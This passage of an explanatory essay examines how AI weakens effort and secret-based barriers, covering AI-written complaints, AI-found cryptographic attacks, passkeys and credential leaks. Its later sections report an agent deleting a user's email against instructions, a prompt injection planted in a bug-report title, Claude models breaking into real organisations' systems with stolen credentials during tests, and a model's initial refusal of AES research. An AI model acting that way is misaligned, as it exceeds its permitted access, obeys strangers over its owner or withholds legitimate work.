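Cohen-Sasson also searched 12,842 complaints for signs of AI drafting, such as unusually even sentence lengths and words that language models overuse. The share of freely written complaints with this pattern was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release. The surge makes up about 35% of the later filings, so visible AI drafting is too rare to account for all of it. This comparison is rough, because the text sample covers only two categories of case and the method misses AI text that people rewrote. It also misses people who decided to sue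 after asking a chatbot and then wrote the complaint alone. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but the study does not establish that AI caused the surge.

Evidence from other government services is broader but weaker. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions, counting only those that officials or a reputable outside source attributed to AI. Officials made that attribution in 58 cases. In most cases, people used a language model to write the text and handled the rest themselves. Submissions often became longer or more complex, and some letters to German social courts ran to over 4,000 pages. Claimants there now challenge refusals more often because doing so is easy, although there is no evidence that their chances have improved. This is what the formula predicts when *c* falls and *q* stays the same.

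Because of how they selected their cases, Schmitz and colleagues cannot show how common such surges are or how much of the growth AI caused. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released.

### The valid claims that effort kept out

Requiring effort filters claims by what the applicant expects to gain rather than by merit. In the invented example, an honest customer would not spend $13 to recover an $8 overcharge, but a dishonest one would spend it for a 10% chance of $1,000. The cost also differs between people. A customer who needs three hours to write the complaint, at a cost of $60, gives up a genuine claim worth $50. Software that writes the complaint for ten cents lets in both that customer and dishonest ones.

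Schmitz and colleagues write that friction disproportionately deters people who are poorer or less comfortable with computers. Some governments knowingly tolerate or even maintain this burden because it holds down the number of claims. Demand can rise quickly when the burden falls. Reports to the city of Boston increased by 33% after it introduced an app for requesting services. A welfare office that budgeted for many eligible people not to apply will spend more than it planned when applying becomes easier, but much of the extra money will go to people who were already entitled to it.

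The court data are less encouraging. Plaintiffs whose complaints looked AI-written were more likely to be appearing for the first time in the sample (79.4%, against 70.2% for other freely written complaints), which suggests that AI did more than help habitual litigants file faster. But judges dismissed 61.1% of the completed cases in the AI-flagged group, compared with 53.6% of the others. Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting from access to justice for this reason. The study found no improvement in win rates, although it had few wins to compare, since the AI-flagged group won about three of 47 clear judgments. If more people sued, even an unchanged win rate would mean more successful plaintiffs, and some people value a hearing even when they lose.

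The benefit of losing this friction depends on what the applicants are competing for. A valid bug report lets the curl project fix a flaw that might have harmed its users, whether a person or a program found it. A vacancy goes to one person, so extra applications mostly lower everyone's odds and give the employer more to read. The case for welcoming writing that takes little effort is therefore much stronger for benefits and refunds than for jobs.

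### What institutions put in its place

Governments responded in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, usually in small ways. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases and added friction in 14. The common substitutes rely on different kinds of barrier:

| Substitute | Kind of barrier | How an applicant with an AI agent gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a summary in the applicant's own words | Capability gap | The agent writes a short, plain summary |
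| Machine triage | Capability gap | The agent writes a better application |
| In-person interview | Capability gap, but a wide one | The applicant has to attend |
| Cap per account | Secret-based, if accounts are hard to get | The applicant opens more accounts |
| Verified identity | Secret-based, plus accountability if false claims bring penalties | The applicant lends the agent a login |
| Fee | None of the three | The applicant pays |

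Asking people to write differently is the easiest response and probably the weakest, because a language model can follow the same instructions. In its current policy, the curl project tells reporters to explain the problem briefly "in your own human voice". Ireland's data protection regulator, facing a surge in AI-written complaints, has asked for "something short and to the point", as Brennan (2026) reports in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*. Such requests may still save readers time.

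Machine triage, in which software sorts or checks what arrives, reduces the work of reading, so the office can cope with more letters even if it turns none away. Officials in Britain have used it to analyse public comments on planning, and officials in Brazil to detect fake medical certificates. However, many countries restrict automated decisions by government, so a person often still has to decide the case. Interviews stop software well, but they take up both sides' time and shut out people who cannot travel.

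A fee can replace effort as a filter. In the invented example, a $10 fee would again deter the frivolous customer but not the genuine one. Refunding the fee to customers who win would target frivolous claims better, because the frivolous customer would expect to lose $9.50 and the genuine one only $5. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after a wave of AI-written ones. Many jurisdictions prohibit fees for welfare applications, and a fee that deters a casual claimant can also deter a poor one with a good case.

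Some institutions ration their attention instead of making it harder to apply. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) reports that Britain's information regulator gives priority to complaints with a public benefit. The British Academy, which funds research, chooses partly at random among applications above a scoring cut-off, so polishing an application beyond that point gains nothing. In October, curl began handling less serious flaws in public so that outsiders could share the work. Stenberg accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them.

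Caps and lotteries both need a way to tell applicants apart. curl now allows each contributor two open pull requests (proposed code changes), but someone with five accounts could have ten. A lottery has the same weakness if one person can enter many times. Schmitz and colleagues therefore recommend adding digital identity checks to the most exposed services, which would let an office enforce a limit per person and fill in details it already holds. The checks would stop one operator from posing as a thousand claimants, while still letting each claimant use an agent to do the writing. The limit would depend on how hard it is to obtain another person's login, regardless of how well the software writes.

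## Secrets a machine cannot compute

A puzzle contains the information needed to solve it, but a login relies on a secret or a key pair that the customer and the service set up in advance. The service later checks whether the visitor has it. If the secret is random, even a better model can't infer it from what is on the screen.

### Guessing a random number

Suppose a computer picks a six-digit code at random. All one million codes are equally likely, and a wrong guess reveals only that this one code was wrong. With five different guesses, a child and the best AI model of 2026 therefore have the same chance of guessing the code, 5 in a million.

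This holds only if the code is random. People who choose their own numbers favour birthdays and simple patterns, and a program that exploits this does better than chance. A password that someone made up is therefore partly a capability-gap barrier, and a model that has read everything that person ever posted might be rather good at guessing it.

Short codes also need the limit on tries. A program that could check guesses without a limit would get through all million codes in less than a second. The limit usually applies to each account separately, so someone who makes five guesses at each of 200,000 accounts gets into one of them on average. Automation reduces the effort this attack takes, but each guess is no more likely to be right.

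Longer secrets need no limit. Cryptographers measure them in bits of security, the base-2 logarithm of the work needed to find the secret, so each extra bit doubles the work. A six-digit code has about 20 bits. A random 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and a machine that tested 10^18 of them every second would need

2^128 / 10^18 ≈ 3.4 × 10^20 seconds ≈ 10^13 years

to try them all. That is several hundred times the age of the universe, and on average the search would take half as long. Making the machine a million times faster still leaves ten million years, and the defender can cancel the improvement by adding 20 bits to the key, at almost no cost.

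Key pairs are more vulnerable than this suggests, because anyone who has the public key could in principle compute the private one. No known method is fast enough to do this, but the known methods are still much faster than trying every key. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key, the type most modern logins use, therefore gives about 128 bits of security, and a 2,048-bit key of the older RSA type gives about 112. Nobody has proved that a much faster method doesn't exist. Mathematical skill can therefore help an attacker, and a single discovery could remove many bits of security at once.

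### A login with a hardware token

When a customer registers a hardware token with a website, the token creates a new key pair and gives the website the public half. Each later login then goes as follows:

1. The website sends a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before.
2. The browser adds the address of the website the customer is visiting and passes everything to the token.
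3. The token waits for the customer to touch it.
4. The token signs the challenge and the address with its private key and returns the signature.
5. The website checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

A passkey works the same way, except that the private key is stored in a phone, a computer or a password manager, which may copy it to the customer's other devices. The customer usually uses a fingerprint or a PIN instead of the touch.

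An eavesdropper on this exchange can't reuse the signature, because it covers a number that the website will never send again. A fake bank page can't use the signature it receives either, because that signature covers the fake page's address and the real bank rejects it. One-time codes don't protect against fake pages, since a customer can type a valid code into one.

Touching the token is the one step that software can't do alone, so malicious software or an agent that exceeds its instructions can't use a plugged-in token repeatedly overnight. But basic tokens have no screen, so a person who touches one can't see what they are approving. An agent could request a signature when its user expects to approve something else.

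The website also relies on the device to report that a touch took place, so a program that keeps its own keys can report a touch that never happened. To guard against this, the website can demand an attestation, a statement signed with a second key that the manufacturer built into the device. The attestation identifies the model, so the website can accept only models that require a physical touch.

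### Keys in place of puzzles

Attestation can replace a CAPTCHA even when the visitor doesn't log in. The visitor's phone proves to an issuer, such as the phone's manufacturer, that it is a genuine device. The issuer then signs a token, which the website accepts instead of a solved puzzle. With blind signing, the issuer signs the token without seeing its contents, so it cannot later connect the phone with the visit. Apple introduced a version of this in 2022 called Private Access Tokens. The visitor doesn't have to do anything, which is a large improvement for people who can't see image puzzles.

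The design has no task for machines to get better at. But it proves only that a genuine device took part, and a phone in a rack under software control still counts as genuine. Its strength against bulk abuse therefore depends on how many tokens the issuer gives each device. In a hypothetical example, a $100 phone that lasts a year and gets 100 tokens a day provides 36,500 passes at about 0.3 cents each. With the same cryptography but only ten tokens a day, each pass costs 2.7 cents.

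An agent working on its user's own phone passes a device-key check. That is probably the right result for a website that wants to stop spam, but a device key doesn't help a website that wants a human at the screen. People with old or unusual devices also need another way in, and if that is a picture puzzle, a bot can use it too.

### What Claude found in HAWK and AES

All these logins depend on the mathematics of signatures, and in 2026 AI models began to find flaws in that mathematics. On 28 July, Anthropic published two attacks by its model Claude Mythos Preview. Earlier work with the model had found programming mistakes in cryptographic software, which programmers can correct, but the new attacks were on the algorithms themselves.

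The more serious one concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. HAWK is post-quantum, meaning it is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Its security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Mathematicians had already shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in such a lattice would permit an attack, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could reach until Claude found one.

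The expected work of recovering a private key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, fell from 2^64 to 2^38 steps, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's published code is expected to take about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores (The Hacker News, 2026). The larger versions remain impractical to attack because the new method still takes exponential time. They lost about half their strength, though, and restoring it would require doubling the key size, which removes much of the reason for choosing HAWK. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no real login became weaker.

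The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing at list prices. Experts had studied HAWK for two years without finding it. The researcher who supervised the work had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't a specialist in lattices, and mostly advised on project management. Several copies of Claude worked in parallel. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another made it work.

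The second attack was on AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers routinely study versions with fewer rounds to measure the full cipher's safety margin. Claude removed a guess among 256 possibilities from the best known attack on seven rounds, which made the attack 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of roughly 8 to 10 bits. This does not weaken full AES, and the attack is impractical even against seven rounds because the victim would have to encrypt about 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take over a million years at 10^18 messages a second.

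Claude at first refused to try, saying AES was too well studied for anyone to improve on. A researcher had to keep telling it to look for something worth publishing. The initial refusal offers little reassurance, since anyone can type the same encouragement.

Some follow-up results were proportionally larger. LEA, a cipher for small, low-power devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 of those rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Against the widely used Salsa20 cipher and the older SHA-1 hash function, Claude improved on earlier attacks by less than tenfold. Anthropic warns that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve and might have weaknesses that language models will soon be able to find.

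To track how well language models break ciphers over time, Anthropic and academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin built CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers that anyone can use to test a model. Anthropic says that within the past year, models went from failing to break even the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed.

Checking these results can take longer than finding them. Claude needed about a week for the AES attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that it was correct. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns in a July post on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that models are much better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. The HAWK result was an exception because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key. Any attack good enough to use is also easy for a thief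 to check, so the shortage of expert reviewers slows down scholars far more than criminals.

### Factoring RSA-896

An RSA public key contains a number *N*, the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. A computer can multiply the primes in a fraction of a millisecond, but recovering them from *N* takes so long that researchers have treated it as a public contest since 1991.

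On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, factored the contest number RSA-896 with Claude's help. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026), the page announcing the result, contains little more than the 896-bit number and its two factors, which are enough to prove the result. According to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks such records, the computation took about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 30 years. Weis used up to 2,048 graphics processors for ten days. An engineer at the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260 earlier that month and the 895-bit RSA-270 in November.

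AI made these records possible by improving the engineering. It helped move existing factoring software from ordinary processors to GPUs, and the method underneath, the number field sieve, stayed the same. The work it needs grows roughly as

*L*(*N*) = exp( (64/9)^(1/3) · (ln *N*)^(1/3) · (ln ln *N*)^(2/3) ).

For an 896-bit number, ln *N* is about 621 and the formula gives 2^81.9. For a 2,048-bit number, ln *N* is about 1,420 and the formula gives 2^116.9. RSA-2048, the size in general use, is therefore about 3.5 × 10^10 times harder to factor.

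| Size of *N* | Work, relative to RSA-896 | GPU-years, at 30 for RSA-896 |
|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 bits | 30 | 900 |
| 1,536 bits | 3 million | 90 million |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion | 1 trillion |

A million GPUs would need about a million years to break RSA-2048. The formula leaves out smaller terms and ignores the memory and communication needed in the last stage of the computation, so the estimate is accurate only to about an order of magnitude. Even if it were 1,000 times too high, breaking RSA-2048 would still take a million GPUs about 1,000 years.

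The second row is more worrying. According to the formula, the 2,048 GPUs that Weis had could break RSA-1024 in about five months, if the last stage scales. A large company could now afford to break the 1,024-bit keys that old equipment still relies on, and AI contributed to that without any new mathematics.

### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic published further work by unreleased Claude models on the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards already in use. ML-KEM sets up the keys for encrypted connections, and ML-DSA makes signatures. A panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), had formed days earlier amid rumours that an AI laboratory had broken the internet's encryption. The CIRG's statement is the best guide to what the work affects.

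The main result is an attack for quantum computers. Both standards use structured lattices, in which the data come in blocks with a regular internal pattern that makes the arithmetic faster. If *n* is the size of a block and *k* the number of blocks, the running time of the attack is roughly

*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*),

where poly(*k*) stands for some polynomial in *k*. With *k* fixed, this grows far more slowly with *n* than an exponential does, and cryptographers had not expected any such method to exist. But the standards keep *n* at 256 and get their higher security levels by raising *k*, and the running time rises steeply with *k*. The attack is therefore at its best on very large blocks that nobody uses.

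At the sizes people use, the new quantum attack is much worse than the attacks already known, which are hopeless. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. Anthropic found no better attack on these standards for ordinary computers. It also found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the regular pattern of structured ones, and some of its other findings strengthen the case for using unstructured lattices.

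Experts still disagree about how much the result matters. Just before the papers came out, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured problems no longer counted as hard for quantum computers. He expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices, which need larger keys, and asked why the standards had risked using structured ones to save space. After seeing the paper, he added in an update that the effect on real encryption could depend strongly on whether anyone improves how the running time grows with *k* (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

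Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits advises users of the standards to do nothing for now, arguing that a hurried change of keys is more likely to cause a leak than the attack is (*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, 2026). CIRG recommends continuing to adopt the standards, at the highest security level each application can support, because a quantum computer could break the older systems far more easily. CIRG also expects somebody to improve the attack soon. Continuing to adopt the standards is the sensible course on present evidence, although they looked safer a month earlier.

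Some other recent results are even further from practical use. In October an OpenAI model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems always take exponential time. Later that month, researchers in Bochum published an attack on elliptic curves, which protect most modern logins, that runs on ordinary computers in less than exponential time (kjfriedo, *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a Slovak-language news item). But a proof that a problem gets easier at enormous sizes need not weaken any real key. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input of that size.

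### A weakness that nobody has published

The results so far do not affect deployed keys, apart from short RSA keys, but discoveries that became public in December may. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had privately told the government of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Tsai (2026) collects the warning and the reactions to it in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to move to post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, according to the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報, *OpenAI、Anthropic發現加密技術弱點 專家推測指向橢圓曲線密碼學*, 2026).

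The companies have not named the algorithm. Several cryptographers suspect elliptic curves. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Andy Wang (2026) makes a narrower guess in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*. The NSA tells anyone who can't yet switch to newer algorithms to use the strongest older ones on a list it issued in 2015, so those are presumably still sound. That list left out the 256-bit curve P-256. Wang reasonably infers that the weakness lies in 256-bit curves, but also suspects that the NSA has known about it for a decade, which is speculation.

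If Wang is right about the curves, the discovery directly affects logins, because most passkeys and hardware tokens sign with P-256. The attacker would also need the public key, which a website normally keeps in its own database, but the design does not depend on keeping that key secret.

The harm would depend on how many bits are lost. At 10^18 steps a second, a key that fell from 128 bits to 100 would still take about 40,000 years to break, while one that fell to 80 bits would take two weeks. Officials' statements are consistent with a result much less severe than the 80-bit case. British officials saw no immediate threat, and EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) quotes a joint statement that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. That wording does not rule out an expensive attack on a few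 valuable targets.

This is the strongest evidence so far that progress in AI can erode secret-based barriers, but it is secondhand and outsiders can't check it.

### Quantum computers and the dates for retiring RSA

Well before any of this, governments had planned to retire RSA and elliptic curves because a large quantum computer could break both using Shor's algorithm. The algorithm, published in 1994, factors *N* in a time that grows only as a modest power of the length of *N*, and it breaks elliptic curves in a similar way. Doubling the size of a 1,024-bit RSA key adds 30 bits of security against an ordinary computer but would barely slow down a quantum one.

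The main obstacle to breaking RSA with a quantum computer is hardware. Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher at Google, estimated in 2025 that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than a million noisy qubits, the error-prone basic units of a quantum computer. *Is RSA broken?* gives 21 as the largest number factored with Shor's algorithm on a real machine. Neither figure is enough to predict when RSA-2048 could be broken, but Gidney's estimate shows that better algorithms can reduce the hardware needed even if the machines don't improve.

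Plain random keys resist quantum computers much better. The best general quantum search needs about 2^64 steps, taken in sequence, to find a 128-bit key. At a million steps a second, that would take more than 500,000 years. Dividing the work among many machines helps less than it does with ordinary guessing, because 100 machines finish only ten times sooner.

In a final report in October 2026, NIST set the general US timetable. NIST discourages RSA and elliptic curves of every size after 2030 and forbids them after 2035 in the systems its standards govern. Operators of national security systems have earlier deadlines. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that one falls on 1 January 2027. Cloudflare (2026) brought its own date for full post-quantum protection forward from 2029 to 2027, citing research accelerated by AI.

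### Why the damage comes in jumps

The time to break a key is roughly

*T* = 2^*b* / *r*,

where *b* is its bits of security and *r* is the number of steps the attacker can perform per second. Better chips and better software raise *r*, usually by amounts that people can plan for. The factoring record went from 829 bits in February 2020 to 896 in September 2026, which the sieve formula counts as about seven times more work, or less than 3 bits, in six and a half years.

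A mathematical discovery lowers *b* instead, and can do so suddenly. HAWK-256 lost 26 bits in 60 hours of work. Human mathematicians have made such discoveries too. They found the flaw that made SIKE, another post-quantum candidate, breakable in an hour on a laptop. A scheme can go unbroken for ten years and fail the following week, so its past security is a much weaker guide to its future than it would be for a barrier that erodes steadily.

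AI probably makes the jumps more frequent, since for $100,000 it can now find in about a week what used to take a specialist years, if the specialist found it at all. It should also make the surviving schemes more trustworthy, because a cipher that has withstood a serious search by a strong model has passed a harder test than most ciphers ever faced. CIRG treats Anthropic's failure to weaken unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence that they are secure, and it has asked AI companies to publish their failed attempts and the effort spent on them.

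Replacing the signature scheme can restore the whole barrier. A website asks each customer to register a key for the new scheme at the next login, then deletes the old key. An attack on the old scheme no longer works there, and the customer still only has to touch a button, however long the new key is. A CAPTCHA operator has no such remedy, because a harder puzzle is harder for people too.

Encrypted messages are harder than logins to protect from future breaks in cryptography. Anyone who recorded a message can read it once its encryption is broken, even years later, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. An old login signature is useless to them because it covers a challenge that the website will not send again.

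A replacement scheme has to exist before anyone needs it, and it should fail for different reasons than the original. NIST has chosen HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both, and systems in which engineers can swap schemes quickly. A website's operator can change its software in an afternoon, but a hardware token may have its algorithm built in, in which case someone has to mail every customer a new token.

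During that time the website usually accepts both kinds of key. An attacker who can break the old kind will log in with that, so the barrier stays as weak as the old algorithm until the website stops accepting the old keys.

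## Secrets that are leaked, stolen or lent

A login checks whether the visitor has the right secret, not who the visitor is, how they got the secret or what they mean to do with it. A thief with a customer's password gets in as easily as the customer does, and so does an agent that the customer has asked to pay a bill. A longer key doesn't prevent this, because it is harder to guess but just as easy to copy or hand over.

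Most accounts also have several ways in. A customer may be able to use a passkey, a password with a texted code, or a call to the help desk. If these cost an attacker *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃, breaking into the account costs

min(*c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃).

Suppose forging the passkey's signature would take longer than the age of the universe, stealing the password and code would cost $500, and fooling the help desk would cost $50. The account is then worth attacking for anyone who expects to gain more than $50 from it.

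### How many breaches begin with a stolen login

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from roughly the year to autumn 2025. Of these, 13% began with credential abuse, in which the attacker logs in with somebody else's credentials. Another 31% began with exploited software flaws, 16% with phishing and 6% with pretexting, in which the attacker wins trust with an invented story. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the 2026 edition was the first in the report's 19-year history in which credential theft was not the most common starting point.

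Secrets have probably not become that much safer, even though the share of breaches that began with credential abuse fell from 22% to 13% in a year. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* attributes part of the fall to pretexting becoming a category of its own. The 13% also counts only the first step of each breach, and an intruder who enters through a software flaw may still need a stolen password to reach the next machine. Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 39% of breaches involved credential abuse at some stage. All of these breaches happened before the strongest models of 2026 existed.

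### Reused passwords and published keys

A careful website stores only a scrambled form of each password, which nobody can feasibly reverse. If thieves copy the database, a program can find common passwords by scrambling likely guesses and comparing the results, but long random passwords stay safe.

Reusing a password removes that protection. If someone uses one password on 50 websites, and each has a 1% chance per year of leaking its passwords in readable form, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. However random the password was, that leak opens all 50 accounts, rather than the one it would open if each website had a different password.

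Programs also log in to other programs, usually with long random keys that nobody could guess. But programmers paste these keys into their code and then publish it. GitGuardian counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public code on GitHub, the main website for sharing software, in 2025 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). That was 34% more than in 2024, and up from about 11 million in 2021. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such leaks, so it benefits from alarming totals.

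Public commits (batches of saved changes) grew even faster, by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. GitGuardian also found that commits written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, leaked secrets at about twice the average rate. The tool might be the cause, but the higher rate might also reflect who uses it, since more than half of the active developers made their first public commit that year.

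A leaked key is easy to fix in principle, because the owner can cancel it and issue a new one, but many owners don't. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked when it found them in earlier years, and 77% of those from 2025 still worked, as did 64% of those from 2022. Owners who didn't replace a key fairly soon mostly never did. GitGuardian attributes this to a fear of breaking a running system. Verizon's previous report gave a more encouraging figure, a median of 94 days to deal with a secret leaked on GitHub, according to ASIS International. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they cover different leaks, or Verizon's median excludes leaks that nobody ever fixed.

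Searching public code misses some exposed keys. About 28% of the incidents in GitGuardian's data came entirely from chat and other workplace tools, and private code repositories were six times as likely as public ones to contain a secret. An employee, an intruder or an agent with permission to search a company's files can read these secrets.

### What hardware tokens stopped, and what they didn't

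*New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) describes Google's year-long study of account theft, carried out with two American universities. In the study, a code sent by text message blocked all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of attacks on chosen individuals. A prompt on the user's phone raised the last two figures to 99% and 90%. No user who relied exclusively on hardware tokens fell to targeted phishing, as expected, because a token's signature is useless to a fake website.

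The result still holds for the login itself, but the login is only the start of a visit. After login, the website gives the browser a session token, a random number that the browser sends with every later request so that the customer doesn't have to log in again on each page. Nobody can guess it, but anyone with a copy can continue the visit as the customer. SpyCloud, which sells protection against stolen credentials, warns that extra login checks protect only the moment of login. The thief never gets the private key in the hardware token, so they have to start again when the session ends.

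Criminals collect session tokens and saved passwords with infostealers, malicious programs that copy them from infected computers. Brokers sell the stolen credentials, so a ransomware gang can buy access. Help Net Security reports that half of the ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak had it in the 95 days before the attack. SpyCloud reports that 73% of ransomware victims had an earlier leak or infostealer infection. Neither number is proof that the leak caused the attack, since many companies that escaped ransomware must have had leaks too.

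Most people don't log in with a hardware token or passkey. *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), by the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, reports that 75% of consumers in a ten-country survey had a passkey on at least some accounts. But in data from the password manager Dashlane, passkeys accounted for only 28% of logins at Google, 18% at PayPal and 8% at eBay, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*. At work, 57% of organisations in the FIDO survey still relied mainly on passwords, alone or with a code or phone prompt. Even among security professionals, 43% in one survey used passwords to log in to work, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*.

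These figures all come from organisations that want more people to adopt passkeys. But they all show that passkeys have mostly been added alongside passwords, and a passkey doesn't stop an attacker who can still use the password.

### Getting back in without the key

People lose phones, forget passwords and leave tokens at home. When Google experimentally asked users for extra proof of identity, 38% of them didn't have their phone with them and 34% couldn't recall their secondary email address. A service that never let such people back in would lose customers, so it needs a way to restore access without the usual secret.

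A fallback check is often weaker than the login it replaces. Google sometimes fell back on questions such as where the user had last signed in. These worked well against simple bots but stopped as little as 10% of phishing, because a phisher can put the same question on a fake page and pass the user's answer to Google.

In the FIDO survey, 89% of organisations were confident that they could restore an employee's access after the loss of a passkey. That figure does not measure whether they would restore it to the right person. Among the confident organisations, 51% relied on a recovery process run by administrators and 40% had a manager or colleague vouch for the employee. If the vouching happens over the phone, the check depends on recognising a voice and a plausible story. A machine might then pass the check by imitating someone well enough, even though no machine can compute the account's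 key. This makes the recovery check a capability-gap barrier, which better AI should erode.

Attackers already make such calls. According to Help Net Security, two criminal groups, Lapsus$ and Shiny Hunters, popularised pretexting by phone. In Verizon's data on simulated attacks, the median success rate was 40% higher by voice and text message than by email. Verizon doesn't say how many real calls ended in an account reset, so it is uncertain how important this route is.

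Registering a second token reduces the need for recovery. Suppose a bank has a million customers, each with a 5% chance of losing a token in a year. With one token each, 50,000 customers will need help. If each has two tokens and loses them independently, only 2,500 will, and the bank can spend 20 times as long checking each customer in the same total time. Someone who keeps both tokens on the same key ring gets none of this benefit.

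### Logins that owners lend to agents

An agent needs access to an inbox to tidy it, so the owner gives it a credential. The login works as designed, and no one has guessed or stolen anything. The cryptography still keeps out everyone who lacks the credential, but it doesn't limit what the agent does once it has logged in.

OpenClaw, a free agent released in November 2025, runs on its owner's computer and is most useful with access to nearly everything the owner does online. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told OpenClaw to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her email in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The mail service accepted the deletions because they came from a program with valid access.

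Lending a credential also creates another place it can leak from. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found that some owners had left OpenClaw's control page open to the internet, where a stranger could read every credential the agent held. A quick search found hundreds of such pages. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in published configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software.

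An outsider may be able to misuse a credential without seeing it. Agents read web pages, emails and bug reports, and a stranger can plant instructions in any of these that the agent follows. In January 2026 someone planted an instruction in the title of a report to Cline, a programming assistant that used an AI agent to sort incoming reports. After exploiting several other weaknesses, the attacker got OpenClaw installed on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. Keeping a key inside a chip doesn't prevent this misuse, because the agent can use the key on the stranger's behalf while it stays in the chip.

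### How Claude models got into real systems

Better search skills help a model find a key that somebody has left in view, although better mathematics doesn't help it guess a random one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the clearest examples. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The models' task was to break into fictional companies and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

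The models got in by basic means, such as weak passwords and endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests) that required no login, and used no complex vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials from one company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 others. It got into one company's application partly by reading credentials from an exposed debug page (a diagnostic page for programmers) and partly by exploiting a well-known type of database flaw. The remaining incident, which began in a public software registry, also ended with a model using stolen credentials.

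Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The company later disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside system, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

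Four incidents don't give a success rate, since the tests were never meant to involve real targets. But the 9,000 scans illustrate why machines have an advantage in searching. If one system in 10,000 has a working credential in plain view, a person who checks 50 systems has a 0.5% chance of finding one, while a program that checks 9,000 has a 59% chance.

Criminals can also use AI to search for weak secrets. Krebs on Security cites an Amazon report on an apparently low-skilled, Russian-speaking attacker who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks. The AI services helped find exposed administration ports and weak passwords with no second login check. When the attacker met better defences, they moved on to easier targets. Strong secrets still protected their owners, but weak ones became riskier because more attackers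 could find them.

### Limiting what a stolen secret can do

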